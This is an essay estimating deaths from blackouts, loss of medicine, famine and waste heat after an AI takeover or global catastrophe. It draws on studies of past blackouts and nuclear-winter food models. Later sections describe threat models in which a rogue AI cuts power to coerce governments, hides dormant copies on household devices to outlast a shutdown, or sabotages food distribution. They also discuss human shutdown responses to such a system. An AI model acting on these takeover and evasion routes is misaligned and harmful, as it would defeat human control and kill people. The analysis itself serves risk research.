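If the power failed everywhere for ten hours, tens of thousands of people would probably die. If it stayed off for a year, the loss of medicine and sanitation could kill a few hundred million, not counting those who starved. The ten-hour estimate is based on blackouts that researchers have measured. The one-year estimate is far less certain, because the best-studied long blackout, in Puerto Rico in 2017, lasted months and killed about one person in a thousand.

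### From the grid to the pharmacy

Most deaths in a blackout happen because things people depend on lose power. According to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, the 2003 New York power cut disrupted refrigerators, lifts and the pumps that bring drinking water to buildings with more than six floors. A longer cut also disrupts services that have some backup of their own.

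| Time without power | What typically fails | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Lifts, traffic lights, home medical equipment, water on upper floors, then mobile phone masts as their batteries run down | People on home ventilators or oxygen, and people who run generators or burn charcoal indoors |
| Days | Tap water as storage tanks empty, sewage pumps, petrol stations, then hospital generators as their fuel runs out | Dialysis and intensive-care patients, newborns, frail people in very hot or cold weather |
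| Weeks | Local stocks of insulin and other medicines, chemicals for treating water | People with type 1 diabetes, and anyone drinking dirty water |
| Months | Drug manufacture, vaccination, repairs that need imported parts | Small children, women in childbirth, people with HIV, tuberculosis or heart disease |

These times are approximate, and backup supplies can extend them. Diesel is often the limiting supply. A hospital can run on generators for as long as lorries bring fuel, but the lorries need working depots, and the depots need a refinery. In a regional blackout, the fuel comes from places that still have power, but in a global one, every hospital would be using up a stock that nobody could easily refill.

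These failures also make each other worse. When sewage pumps stop, waste can reach the rivers and wells that people use when their taps run dry. Cholera kills fewer than 1% of patients who are treated promptly, but it can kill up to half of those with severe cases who go untreated. A city that lost both clean water and clinics would therefore have more infections and a higher death rate among the infected.

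How long these failures last depends on whether equipment is broken or only switched off. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on attacks against the grid, described the 2003 blackout in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), the record of a 2008 hearing. A power line sagged onto a tree, and within about an hour most of the north-eastern United States had lost power. Automatic protection disconnected the equipment before anything broke, so engineers restored power within two days. If large transformers had burned out, the outage could have lasted far longer. Representative Roscoe Bartlett said at the hearing that the country didn't make them and would need about a year and a half to buy replacements abroad.

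### Blackouts of hours and days

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Officials confirmed eight deaths, four of them from fires or from fumes given off by substitute sources of heat, light or power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and found no clear excess in Portugal.

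Even the Spanish figure is uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's routine monitoring system and estimated 147 excess deaths, with a range that included zero. Of the 162 comparison days, 11 began a three-day period with a larger excess. The two teams also disagree about which age group had the largest increase, with one finding it among people over 84 and the other among those aged 65 to 84. Over the whole week, the excess in Spain nearly disappears, possibly because some victims were so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway.

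New York's August 2003 blackout was deadlier for its size. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review of storm-related health risks, reports about 90 excess deaths in the city, an increase of 28%. Elderly people may have died after climbing stairs in buildings without working lifts, or because ambulances came late and pharmacies were shut.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas pushed up demand for heating while power plants failed, and roughly 12 million people lost electricity over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The grid operator cut them off to avoid losing the whole system. Svitek (2022), in The Texas Tribune, reports a final official toll of 246 deaths, almost two thirds of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed estimated that 702 more people than expected died in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978,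 according to KUT (2021), a public radio station in Austin. Neighbouring states that had the storm without the widespread blackouts had no spike in deaths, which suggests that most of these people would have survived the cold if their heating had worked.

Nursing homes show the effect on frail people more clearly, because researchers can compare homes that lost power with homes that kept it. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found roughly 25% more deaths within a week in the homes that lost power, and about 10% more within 30 days. The 30-day increase would have been only about 6% if the extra deaths had stopped after the first week, so residents apparently kept dying at a higher rate, and the power cut did more than hasten deaths that were a few days away.

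### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed much of its power grid. Estimates of the death toll range from 64 to more than 5,000, mostly because they count different things.

The government originally counted 64 deaths. Puerto Rico's forensic institute had to confirm each one, which meant taking the body to the capital, San Juan, or sending an examiner to the town. A diabetic who died in November for lack of medicine was unlikely to be counted.

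*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) instead surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about who had died. It estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of the year, with a range of 793 to 8,498. The range is so wide because the whole estimate depends on about 15 extra deaths. The households reported 38 deaths after the storm, when about 23 would have been normal. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, and adjusting for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

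Death registers give a narrower range. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 1,650 more deaths in the six months after the storm than in the same months a year earlier. But many people had left the island, so fewer deaths were to be expected there. Applying the previous year's death rate to the smaller population raises the excess to about 2,200. This adjustment is a little too large if those who left were mostly young, as the household survey suggests. A government-commissioned study estimated 2,975 excess deaths, and a later review of all the estimates accounted for migration and estimated 3,000 to 3,500. The household survey is compatible with any of these numbers, but not with 64.

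Between the storm and the end of the year, households went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. Families blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. About 14% of households had trouble getting medicines, and almost 10% had a problem with breathing equipment that needed power. Cowan and colleagues found that the risk of dying from sepsis rose by 43% and from diabetes by 15%, while cancer deaths hardly changed.

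Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and two centres in Puerto Rico each provide it to 2,000 to 4,000 patients, according to Cowan and colleagues. If treatment had stopped completely, most of those patients would have died within weeks, but recorded deaths from end-stage kidney disease rose by only 66, from 490 to 556. Doctors may have recorded some other deaths under diabetes or heart disease, but most patients evidently kept getting treatment, on the island or off it. Puerto Rico therefore shows the effects of months of badly disrupted medical care, not of its complete loss.

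The next table applies the death rates from these four blackouts to the world's 8.2 billion people.

| Blackout | Time without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people | Same rate worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 4 | 30,000 |
| New York City, 2003 | 1–2 days | 90 | 11 | 90,000 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to 5 days, in a freeze | 702 | 59 of those who lost power | 480,000 |
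| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average | 2,975–4,645 | 900–1,400 | 7–12 million |

The last column, which is not a forecast, probably gives a lower limit for a global failure of the same length, mainly because all four places had help from outside. Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland United States, and many of its people could leave. The effect would also differ for the roughly 700 million people who have no electricity at home. A blackout would change their lives less, but many of them are in poor health and live far from a hospital.

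### People who need treatment to stay alive

In a longer failure, people who can't live without constant treatment would die first. About 4 million people worldwide are on dialysis, and most would die within a week or two without it. About 9 million have type 1 diabetes, and most would die within days or weeks of running out of insulin.

If all 13 million died, that would be 0.16% of humanity. If another 13 million people depend just as heavily on ventilators, oxygen, intensive care or drugs that prevent transplant rejection, the total would rise to 26 million, or 0.3%. More than 30 million people take drugs that keep HIV in check. They would usually live much longer after their pills ran out, but even if all of them were added, the toll would stay below 1%. The end of treatment would kill more people than the First World War did, but it could explain only a small part of the quarter of humanity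 that Greenblatt expects to die in the takeover itself, not counting any later deaths from AI industry.

Medical care can also be lost gradually, while power and water still work. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected that deep cuts to US foreign aid could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The total is close to the number of people who have type 1 diabetes or are on dialysis, but these deaths would be spread over five years and many countries, and most would be from infections and other causes that are already common. The true number depends on how much of the money other donors and governments replace. If an AI system gradually took over public budgets and stopped funding clinics, the deaths might follow a similar pattern, and people could argue for years about whether the AI had caused them.

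We can estimate the effect of losing modern medicine and sanitation altogether from death rates before they existed. Around 3–4% of people died in a typical year then, compared with about 0.8% now. A return to the old rates would mean 180 to 270 million more deaths a year, or 2–3% of humanity. This estimate could be too high, because the old rates include deaths from hunger, and people now know to boil water and wash their hands. It could also be too low, because the world now has many more old people, and huge cities that can't easily dispose of their sewage by hand.

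The death rate would have to rise to about 33 times its normal level to kill a quarter of humanity within a year. Losing hospitals and drugs can't raise it that far. Thirst could in places where all the water comes from machines, such as the Persian Gulf cities that depend on desalination plants. Most other large cities are near a river, a lake or groundwater. Their inhabitants would fall ill from drinking untreated water, but they would not all die of thirst. The worldwide toll would almost certainly not reach tens of per cent unless the food supply failed as well.

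### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

A far higher estimate has circulated in Washington for almost two decades. It claims that up to 90% of Americans would be dead a year after an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the country. The pulse could damage electronics and power lines over a huge area.

The claim's best-known source is an exchange at the 2008 hearing. Bartlett told Graham that he had read an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which a pulse shuts down the whole country. After a year in the novel, 90% of the population is dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." Graham acknowledged that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure. He reasoned that 10% of the population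 would be 30 million, which was probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

Others then repeated the figure. Peter Pry, who had worked for Graham's commission, warned in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) that a pulse or a severe solar storm could kill nine out of ten Americans. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, told lawmakers the same year that two thirds would probably die and that other experts put the loss closer to 90%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?* None of this independently confirms the figure. Popular Mechanics later wrote that the number came straight from the novel. William Forstchen, the novel's author, angrily denied this and said he had taken it from the commission, according to NewsBusters, a conservative media site. Whichever came first, Graham supported the number at the hearing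 with a comparison, not a model of who would die and when.

The estimate depends on the year chosen for comparison. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, which fits Graham's figure. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes another commissioner, Lowell Wood, comparing life after a long blackout to the 1880s. The country had about 50 million people in 1880, so the same reasoning would leave 17% of the population alive instead of 10%. Wood said that the deaths would run into the tens of millions, perhaps many more, but also that most Americans would die. For a country of 300 million, those statements could differ by more than 100 million deaths.

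A bigger problem is that Graham's argument is about how many people the land could support without modern technology, which doesn't show that the population would fall to that level within a year. It would fall that fast only if there were almost no repairs and no foreign aid, and stored food ran out or never reached people. On the other hand, Americans in 1880 had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, so a modern population forced to rely on that technology could do worse at first.

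Experts also disagree about whether a pulse would cause such a long blackout. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, estimated fairly limited damage to transformers. According to a 2019 rebuttal in OTH Journal, EPRI assumed that the slow-acting part of the pulse would be only 41% as strong as Soviet test data suggest is possible. Some sceptics, including an analyst in The National Interest's *The World Won't End*, think the threat is popular because it makes a good story.

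Deaths measured in past blackouts can't settle whether 90% of people would die. Puerto Rico lost about 0.1% of its population in a power failure that lasted months, and even a full return to the death rates of the past would kill only a few per cent in a year. Nearly all the deaths in the 90% claim would therefore have to come from starvation and violence, so the claim depends mainly on what happens to the food supply.

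### Would an AI cut off its own electricity?

As long as AI systems depend on power stations with human staff, they are unlikely to black out the whole world deliberately and permanently.

That dependence offers less protection to any particular city. Data centres use only a few per cent of the world's electricity, so an AI system could in principle keep its own supply running while it cut off everyone else. This would be difficult in practice, because the plants it kept would need fuel, spare parts and workers, and suddenly losing most customers can make a grid unstable. Cutting off a single country would be much easier, and might be enough to make its government surrender. The number of deaths would then depend on how long the government held out.

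Cyberattacks have already caused short blackouts. In December 2015, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. They could do this because they could reach the substations and the equipment was mostly intact. An AI that could also stop the crews, or break transformers that take a year to replace, would be much more dangerous.

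AI systems could also cause a blackout unintentionally. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes many systems competing for resources so quickly that they use up energy or other essentials before people can intervene. The systems' own need for electricity would not prevent this, just as fishing fleets have overfished stocks they depend on.

### Deaths from trying to stop a rogue AI

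People might have a stronger motive than any AI to turn off the power everywhere. If a hostile system had copied itself across the world's computers, cutting off their electricity could be one of the few ways left to stop it.

Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of response. The mildest affects at most a single data centre, the next shuts down computing clusters and parts of the network, and the most drastic switches off critical infrastructure such as power and industrial production. He expects the most drastic response to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so he would reserve it for when humanity was about to lose control. His figure of billions refers to people affected, not deaths. A one-day shutdown at New York's death rate would kill around 90,000 people, while one that lasted for months could kill many millions.

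If only the networks were disconnected, the water pumps would keep running at first. But shops, pharmacies and ports rely on computers to order and move almost everything they handle, and Gruetzemacher thinks that an outage of several days could cause severe shortages. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) also considers a more extreme measure, a deliberate high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. This would cause the kind of damage that Graham's commission feared and, unlike an orderly shutdown, could break equipment that people would need for recovery.

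The length of a deliberate shutdown might depend mainly on how long it takes to find every copy of the AI, rather than on repairs. Gruetzemacher warns that if people turned everything back on before the AI was gone, they would face the same threat again. The AI could hide dormant copies of itself on ordinary household devices, and these could become active when the power came back. Engineers who could restart a grid in two days might therefore have to leave it off for weeks while others searched for those copies, and hospitals would run out of diesel in that time. The searchers might never be certain that they had found every copy.

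Officials would also have to decide quickly and with poor information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response. A shutdown ordered on a false alarm could kill millions of people, which is why Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns.

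Whether a shutdown would save lives depends on how much it lowers the chance of a takeover. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover and its aftermath would kill half of humanity on average, counting all causes. If that is right, a shutdown that killed 0.1% of people, as the Puerto Rican blackout did, would have to cut the chance of a takeover by more than 0.2 percentage points to save lives on average. A shutdown that killed 3% would have to cut it by more than 6 points, and one that killed 25% by more than 50. This counts only deaths, not the value of keeping control of the future, which many people would consider worth a great deal more.

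Preparation would reduce the harm. Gruetzemacher recommends food reserves, secure supplies of medicines and backup power, partly because leaders who expect a shutdown to be survivable are more likely to order one in time. He adds that an AI system might then be less likely to attempt a takeover, because it could no longer count on fear of the consequences to prevent a shutdown.

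## How many would starve if farming and trade broke down?

Famine is the only indirect cause of death that could plausibly kill billions of people within a few years. The toll would depend on how food was used and distributed as well as on the size of the harvest, because the world grows far more food than people eat. If farms lost their fertiliser, fuel and electricity, the remaining crops could probably still feed everyone, but only if the grain now fed to animals were delivered to people to eat instead. Otherwise, about two people in five might have nothing to eat. After the worst nuclear war that researchers have modelled, the share could be four in five.

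People starve when farms grow too little food, when the food can't reach them, or when they can't pay for it. Each problem needs a different remedy. Money would save a labourer who can't afford the food in a well-stocked market, but it wouldn't feed a city that lorries can't reach.

### Farming without industry

About half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, according to a commonly cited estimate. Making the fertiliser takes a lot of energy, so a long worldwide blackout would stop production. Farms would also lose pesticides, diesel and irrigation pumps.

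In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how far harvests would fall if farmers lost their supplies. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and compared yields in cells that used different amounts of nitrogen, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They used these differences to predict each cell's yield after such a loss.

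Stocks of fuel and fertiliser would limit the damage in the first year. The world has enough diesel above ground to run its farm machinery for about a year, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser would be left, and electric irrigation would stop at once. From the second year, farmers would have no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide, so they would plough with cattle and spread the manure on their fields.

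| Crop | Yield lost in the first year | Yield lost in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

North America and Oceania would lose almost 48% in the later years, and Europe and South America about 44%. Africa would lose about 26%, because many of its farmers already use few industrial supplies.

In parts of Central Europe the loss reaches 75%, because the effects of losing each input multiply. Going from the heaviest to the lightest use of nitrogen cuts wheat yields by 45%, and the same change in pesticide use cuts them by 39%. A field that lost both would keep about a third of its yield (0.55 × 0.61), and losing tractors would reduce that further.

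Real losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable data on seeds, yet most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy from large companies, and seed saved from those plants may do badly. Many farmers have also never worked with oxen. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at 60%. But fields that get no fertiliser today may be poor in other ways too, so comparing them with fertilised fields may exaggerate the effect of fertiliser.

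### A calorie budget

If the harvest shrank by 45%, fewer than 45% of people could starve, because much of what farms grow doesn't feed people directly. In 2010, the average person had about 2,850 kilocalories of food available each day and wasted roughly a fifth of it at home, leaving about 2,300. Plant foods supplied 82% of the 2,850 but used only 43% of the crops by weight, so the whole crop contained roughly 5,500 kilocalories per person per day. Animals ate much of the rest, and some was used for seed, spoiled or went to industry.

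The next table compares two responses to a smaller harvest. In one, people keep using crops as they do now, and the supply of meat and milk shrinks along with everything else. In the other, they eat all the crops now used for animal feed and biofuel, lose 15% of the harvest to seed, spoilage and remaining industrial uses, and waste only 10% of their food at home. A person counts as fed at 2,100 kilocalories a day.

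| Harvest lost | Food per person, crops used as now | Share of people it could feed | Food per person, crops diverted to people | Share of people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,600 kcal | 76% | 2,950 kcal | Everyone |
| 45% | 1,250 kcal | 60% | 2,300 kcal | Everyone |
| 60% | 900 kcal | 44% | 1,700 kcal | 80% |

These figures are rough, but their starting point is close to a published estimate. In the table, today's food supply meets 109% of the world's minimum needs, compared with about 116% in Rivers, Hinge and colleagues' *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*.

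If 45% of the harvest were lost, diverting crops to feed people would add about 1,050 kilocalories per person. Roughly 150 of these would come from wasting less food at home, perhaps 70 from biofuels, and nearly all the rest from animal feed, even after subtracting the lost meat and milk. On these assumptions, the world could lose about half its harvest before anyone had to starve. Losses in the model by Moersdorf and colleagues are just below that level, but the older estimate is 60%, a loss that would leave 1.6 billion people without food.

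Those numbers assume that some people get enough food and the rest get none. Equal sharing would help if the shortage was modest. At 1,700 kilocalories each a day, everybody would grow thin and weak, but many might live for a long time. At 1,250, people would get barely more than their bodies burn at rest. Few could do farm work by hand, so equal sharing might kill more people than feeding some of them properly.

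Unequal sharing can cause a famine even when there is enough food for everyone. Suppose the harvest falls by 45% and a quarter of humanity keeps eating and wasting as the average person does now, meat included. Each of them uses 5,500 kilocalories of crops a day, about twice what a person needs on the frugal diet. The remaining crops could feed only another 60% of humanity, and the other 15%, or 1.2 billion people, would get nothing.

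### Nuclear winter

Researchers estimated that the largest of six nuclear war scenarios would directly kill 360 million people, and they also modelled the famine that would follow. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and dim the sun for years. The researchers put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to simulate crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war.

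| War | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food after two years | Share of the population studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 16 | 926 million | 14% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 50 kilotons | 27 | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 2.1 billion | 31% |
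| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the largest war, farmland cools by almost 15°C on average at the worst point, and crop production falls by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The study used the 2010 population, but 80% of today's population would be about 6.5 billion people.

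The 5.3 billion are people whose own countries could not feed them, and the researchers infer that they would die. The researchers assumed that countries stop trading food, people eat all the stored food in the first year, half of the animal feed goes to people, and farmers don't switch to hardier crops. They also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing.

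By the study's estimates, everyone would have enough food even with 47 million tonnes of soot if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that war therefore depends on closed borders and how people use their crops, as well as on the cold. In the largest war, there would be far too little food even if people shared it equally. The study omits problems that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

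Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, writes that views on whether modern cities would burn well enough range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, expect much milder effects, but outsiders can't easily get their data and code to check this. The pessimistic studies come from a small group of researchers, and many rely on the same simulations. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, notes that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Its committee thinks countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them, and its large scenario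 has 2,000 warheads instead of 4,400.

Newer crop modelling gives similar losses. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, found that maize production could fall by 7% after the smallest war and by 80% after the largest, and take seven to 12 years to recover. Ultraviolet damage to crops would peak six to eight years after the war and could cause a second decline. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses the older famine estimates and, in some scenarios, adds more than 75,000 deaths from skin cancer, far fewer than the deaths from hunger. Nobody has tested the crop models against the dim light of a nuclear winter, and Jehn reports that the first growth-chamber trials are still under way.

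### Food that can't reach people

Some people would go hungry if trade stopped, even with normal harvests. Rivers and colleagues calculate that without food trade, countries could meet only 94% of the world's food needs, even if they rationed food and fed people before animals. The missing 6% would feed about 490 million people.

Stored food would delay starvation. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's reserves equal four to seven months of consumption, while Jehn estimates about nine months. A six-month reserve could replace all food production for six months or cover a 45% shortfall for about 13 months, but only if people began rationing before they felt the shortage.

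The stores are also spread very unevenly. Richards (2025) calculates in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that American food stocks would last 21 to 22 months in September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months in December. This assumes that Americans ration food, waste less and stop feeding crops to animals.

These stocks make it hard to believe that a shortage of food alone would starve 90% of Americans within a year of losing power. American farms grow so much animal feed that they could lose nearly half their output without causing a shortage, if people ate some of the feed. In one of the smaller nuclear wars above, the American food supply falls by 46% if farmers feed animals as usual, but by only 0.5% if half of the feed goes to people. For nearly 90% of Americans to starve, most of the food would have to sit in silos or rot because nobody could process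 and deliver it.

A long enough blackout could cause famine. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (2024), Blouin, Herwix and colleagues modelled how the food supply depends on electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers. They checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and then applied it to the United States. If a cyberattack shut down the American grid for weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough food for everyone if they shared it fairly. If recovery from an electromagnetic pulse took a year, the result could be famine.

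Countries that import their food could run short sooner. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. They found that most countries would lose 25–50% of their imports after a worldwide collapse of infrastructure, and 50–100% after a nuclear winter with 37 million tonnes of soot, which would hit the main exporters hardest.

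These figures are probably too low, because they are based on the assumption that each country's exports would fall only in proportion to its harvest. A country that lost 30% of its harvest might well stop exporting food altogether. Several governments restricted food exports during the price crisis of 2007–08, early in the Covid-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though the world was nowhere near running out of food. Each restriction makes other governments more nervous about their own supply, so restrictions tend to spread.

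### Food that people can't afford

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, or 3–5% of the province's population. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. In his account, wartime spending drove up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers. Fishermen and barbers suffered too, because their customers had less money left after buying rice. Some historians think the harvest was worse than the official figures show, so Sen may have underestimated the shortage. But a poor harvest alone can't explain why labourers starved while people with secure jobs in Calcutta ate.

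In Sen's theory, people starve when the food they can grow, buy with wages or savings, and receive from the state or their family adds up to too little. If a labourer spends 60% of her pay on food and food prices triple while her pay stays the same, she can buy only 56% of her usual food, even if she spends nothing on rent or medicine. If her pay also halves, she can buy 28%. Rivers and colleagues assume the same tripling of prices after a nuclear war and count it as a benefit because it would make people waste less. They acknowledge that soaring prices could also put food out of reach of the world's poor.

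Gradual disempowerment could also leave people unable to afford food, even if shops were full and prices had not risen. People with only their labour to sell would have no income if AI replaced them.

The comparison with Bengal is weak in several ways. In Bengal, soldiers and city workers ate the rice that labourers could no longer buy, whereas AI systems would compete with people for land, water and energy rather than food. If robots also made farming much cheaper, food prices might fall along with wages. Hundreds of millions of the world's poorest people grow much of their own food, and they would be safe from unemployment as long as they kept their land. Bengal's labourers were also poor and lived under a colonial government at war, which could ignore them more easily than an elected government could ignore most of its voters.

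Sen also argued that famines don't happen in functioning democracies with a free press, because a government that lets people starve loses the next election. If he is right, unemployed people would be in greater danger once AI systems had taken over their governments, because losing an election would no longer matter.

### Could new foods prevent the famine?

Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), where Denkenberger and Jehn work, argue that preparation could prevent most deaths even in an extreme nuclear winter. They study "resilient foods" that need little sunlight or warmth, including seaweed, hardy crops such as potatoes and sugar beet planted in the tropics, sugar made from wood, and edible bacteria that live on natural gas.

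Rivers and colleagues simulated the food supply month by month for ten years after the largest nuclear war. The table gives the share of the world's food needs that countries could meet in the worst month.

| Response | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 15% | – |
| People waste less and gradually stop using food for feed and fuel | 29% | 52% |
| They also save food for the coldest years and always feed people before animals | 51% | 69% |
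| They also produce resilient foods on a huge scale | 68% | 109% |

If trade continues and every adaptation is made, nobody has to starve. Without trade, the same adaptations leave 32% of people, or about 2.6 billion, without food. Rivers and colleagues treat these results as upper limits on how many people could be fed, because they leave out continued fighting, riots, economic collapse and broken infrastructure.

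Preparing, through research and pilot plants, would cost only an estimated $30 million to $300 million, but the effort after the disaster would be enormous. The seaweed farms alone would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what factories produced in 2016. Richards finds that feeding the whole United States on gas-fed bacteria would take 16% of the country's natural gas, 6% of its electricity and about $530 billion worth of new factories. If all crops died in September without warning, the country could probably build the factories before its food ran out, but with little room for error. The bacteria would not provide complete nutrition.

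Most of these foods depend on working industry, so they would be of little use if the crisis began with a collapse of the power grid, and people would need older methods. Cole (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, concludes that such methods could in theory feed everyone several times over. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, consider both disasters together and estimate that farmers with draught animals could feed over half of today's population by the fourth year. But the world's food stores would run out long before then, so many of the people those farms could feed would already be dead.

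Cooperation matters as much as technology. *Expansion of cropland area during an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* estimates that new farmland could meet 34% of the world's calorie needs after a year if countries traded land-clearing equipment, but only 9% if they didn't. Jehn's review concludes that people could produce enough food in a nuclear winter with current technology, and that the hard part would be trade, distribution and coordination. He adds that almost nobody has studied how to keep countries cooperating after such a disaster. His group promotes resilient foods, so it has some reason to be optimistic about them, but he is frank about the plan's weakest point.

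Britain managed something similar on a smaller scale in the Second World War. The government rationed food, controlled prices and got farmers to grow more staple crops, and the diet of the poorest people improved. But it also had a working civil service, the trust of most citizens, and ships that kept arriving despite submarine attacks, all of which an AI takeover might remove.

The ALLFED models also assume that nobody is sabotaging the food supply. An AI system trying to starve people could hold ships in port, cut the power to food factories or forge orders to rationing officials. A few false reports of shortages might be enough, since they could set off hoarding and export bans. But a system trying to keep people alive could probably organise rationing better than any government.

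Even a hostile AI would find some people hard to starve. It could easily find and disable gas-fed food factories, which are large, few and dependent on pipelines, but it would have much more trouble stopping millions of families from growing cassava or potatoes by hand. The people most likely to survive a deliberate famine would therefore be small farmers in places that use little fertiliser or fuel, many of them in Africa, as long as the climate stayed warm enough for their crops and nobody seized the harvest.

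## Would the survivors be killed later by AI industry?

The small farmers most likely to survive a famine would still need rain, soil and a tolerable climate. A fast-growing AI industry could deprive them of all three, even if no AI system aimed to kill them. Greenblatt and Soares disagree about how strong a reason an AI would need to prevent this. Their disagreement explains much of the gap between estimates that half of humanity would die and estimates that everyone would.

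### Machines that build machines

An AI industry could outgrow the human economy once robots can build more robots. *The industrial explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a first stage in which AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output about tenfold. People would still be useful during this stage. Robots would then take over manual work, so the size of the human workforce would no longer limit growth.

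Each year, American factories produce value equal to about half that of their buildings and machines. If all of it went into new factories, the number of factories could double in about two years, and Forethought's researchers think that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. The researchers guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

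Suppose that the industry's doubling time halves after every three doublings, and that the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The total stays under six years however many doublings follow, so the industry would hit some physical limit before then. Robots might eventually double in number in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But if one essential kind of machine stayed slow to build, it could hold back everything else.

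### Heat, land and waste

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts, so waste heat hardly matters now. But using 100 times as much energy would add 4 watts per square metre, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use would reach that level in fewer than seven doublings.

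Their formula for the resulting warming, with the Earth's present values filled in, is

warming = 288 × [(1 + *Q* ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

where *Q* is the extra heat in watts per square metre, 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins (about 15°C), and 238 is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs per square metre.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings needed | Extra heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
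|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1°C |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 | 1.2°C |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 40 | 11°C |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 400 | 80°C |

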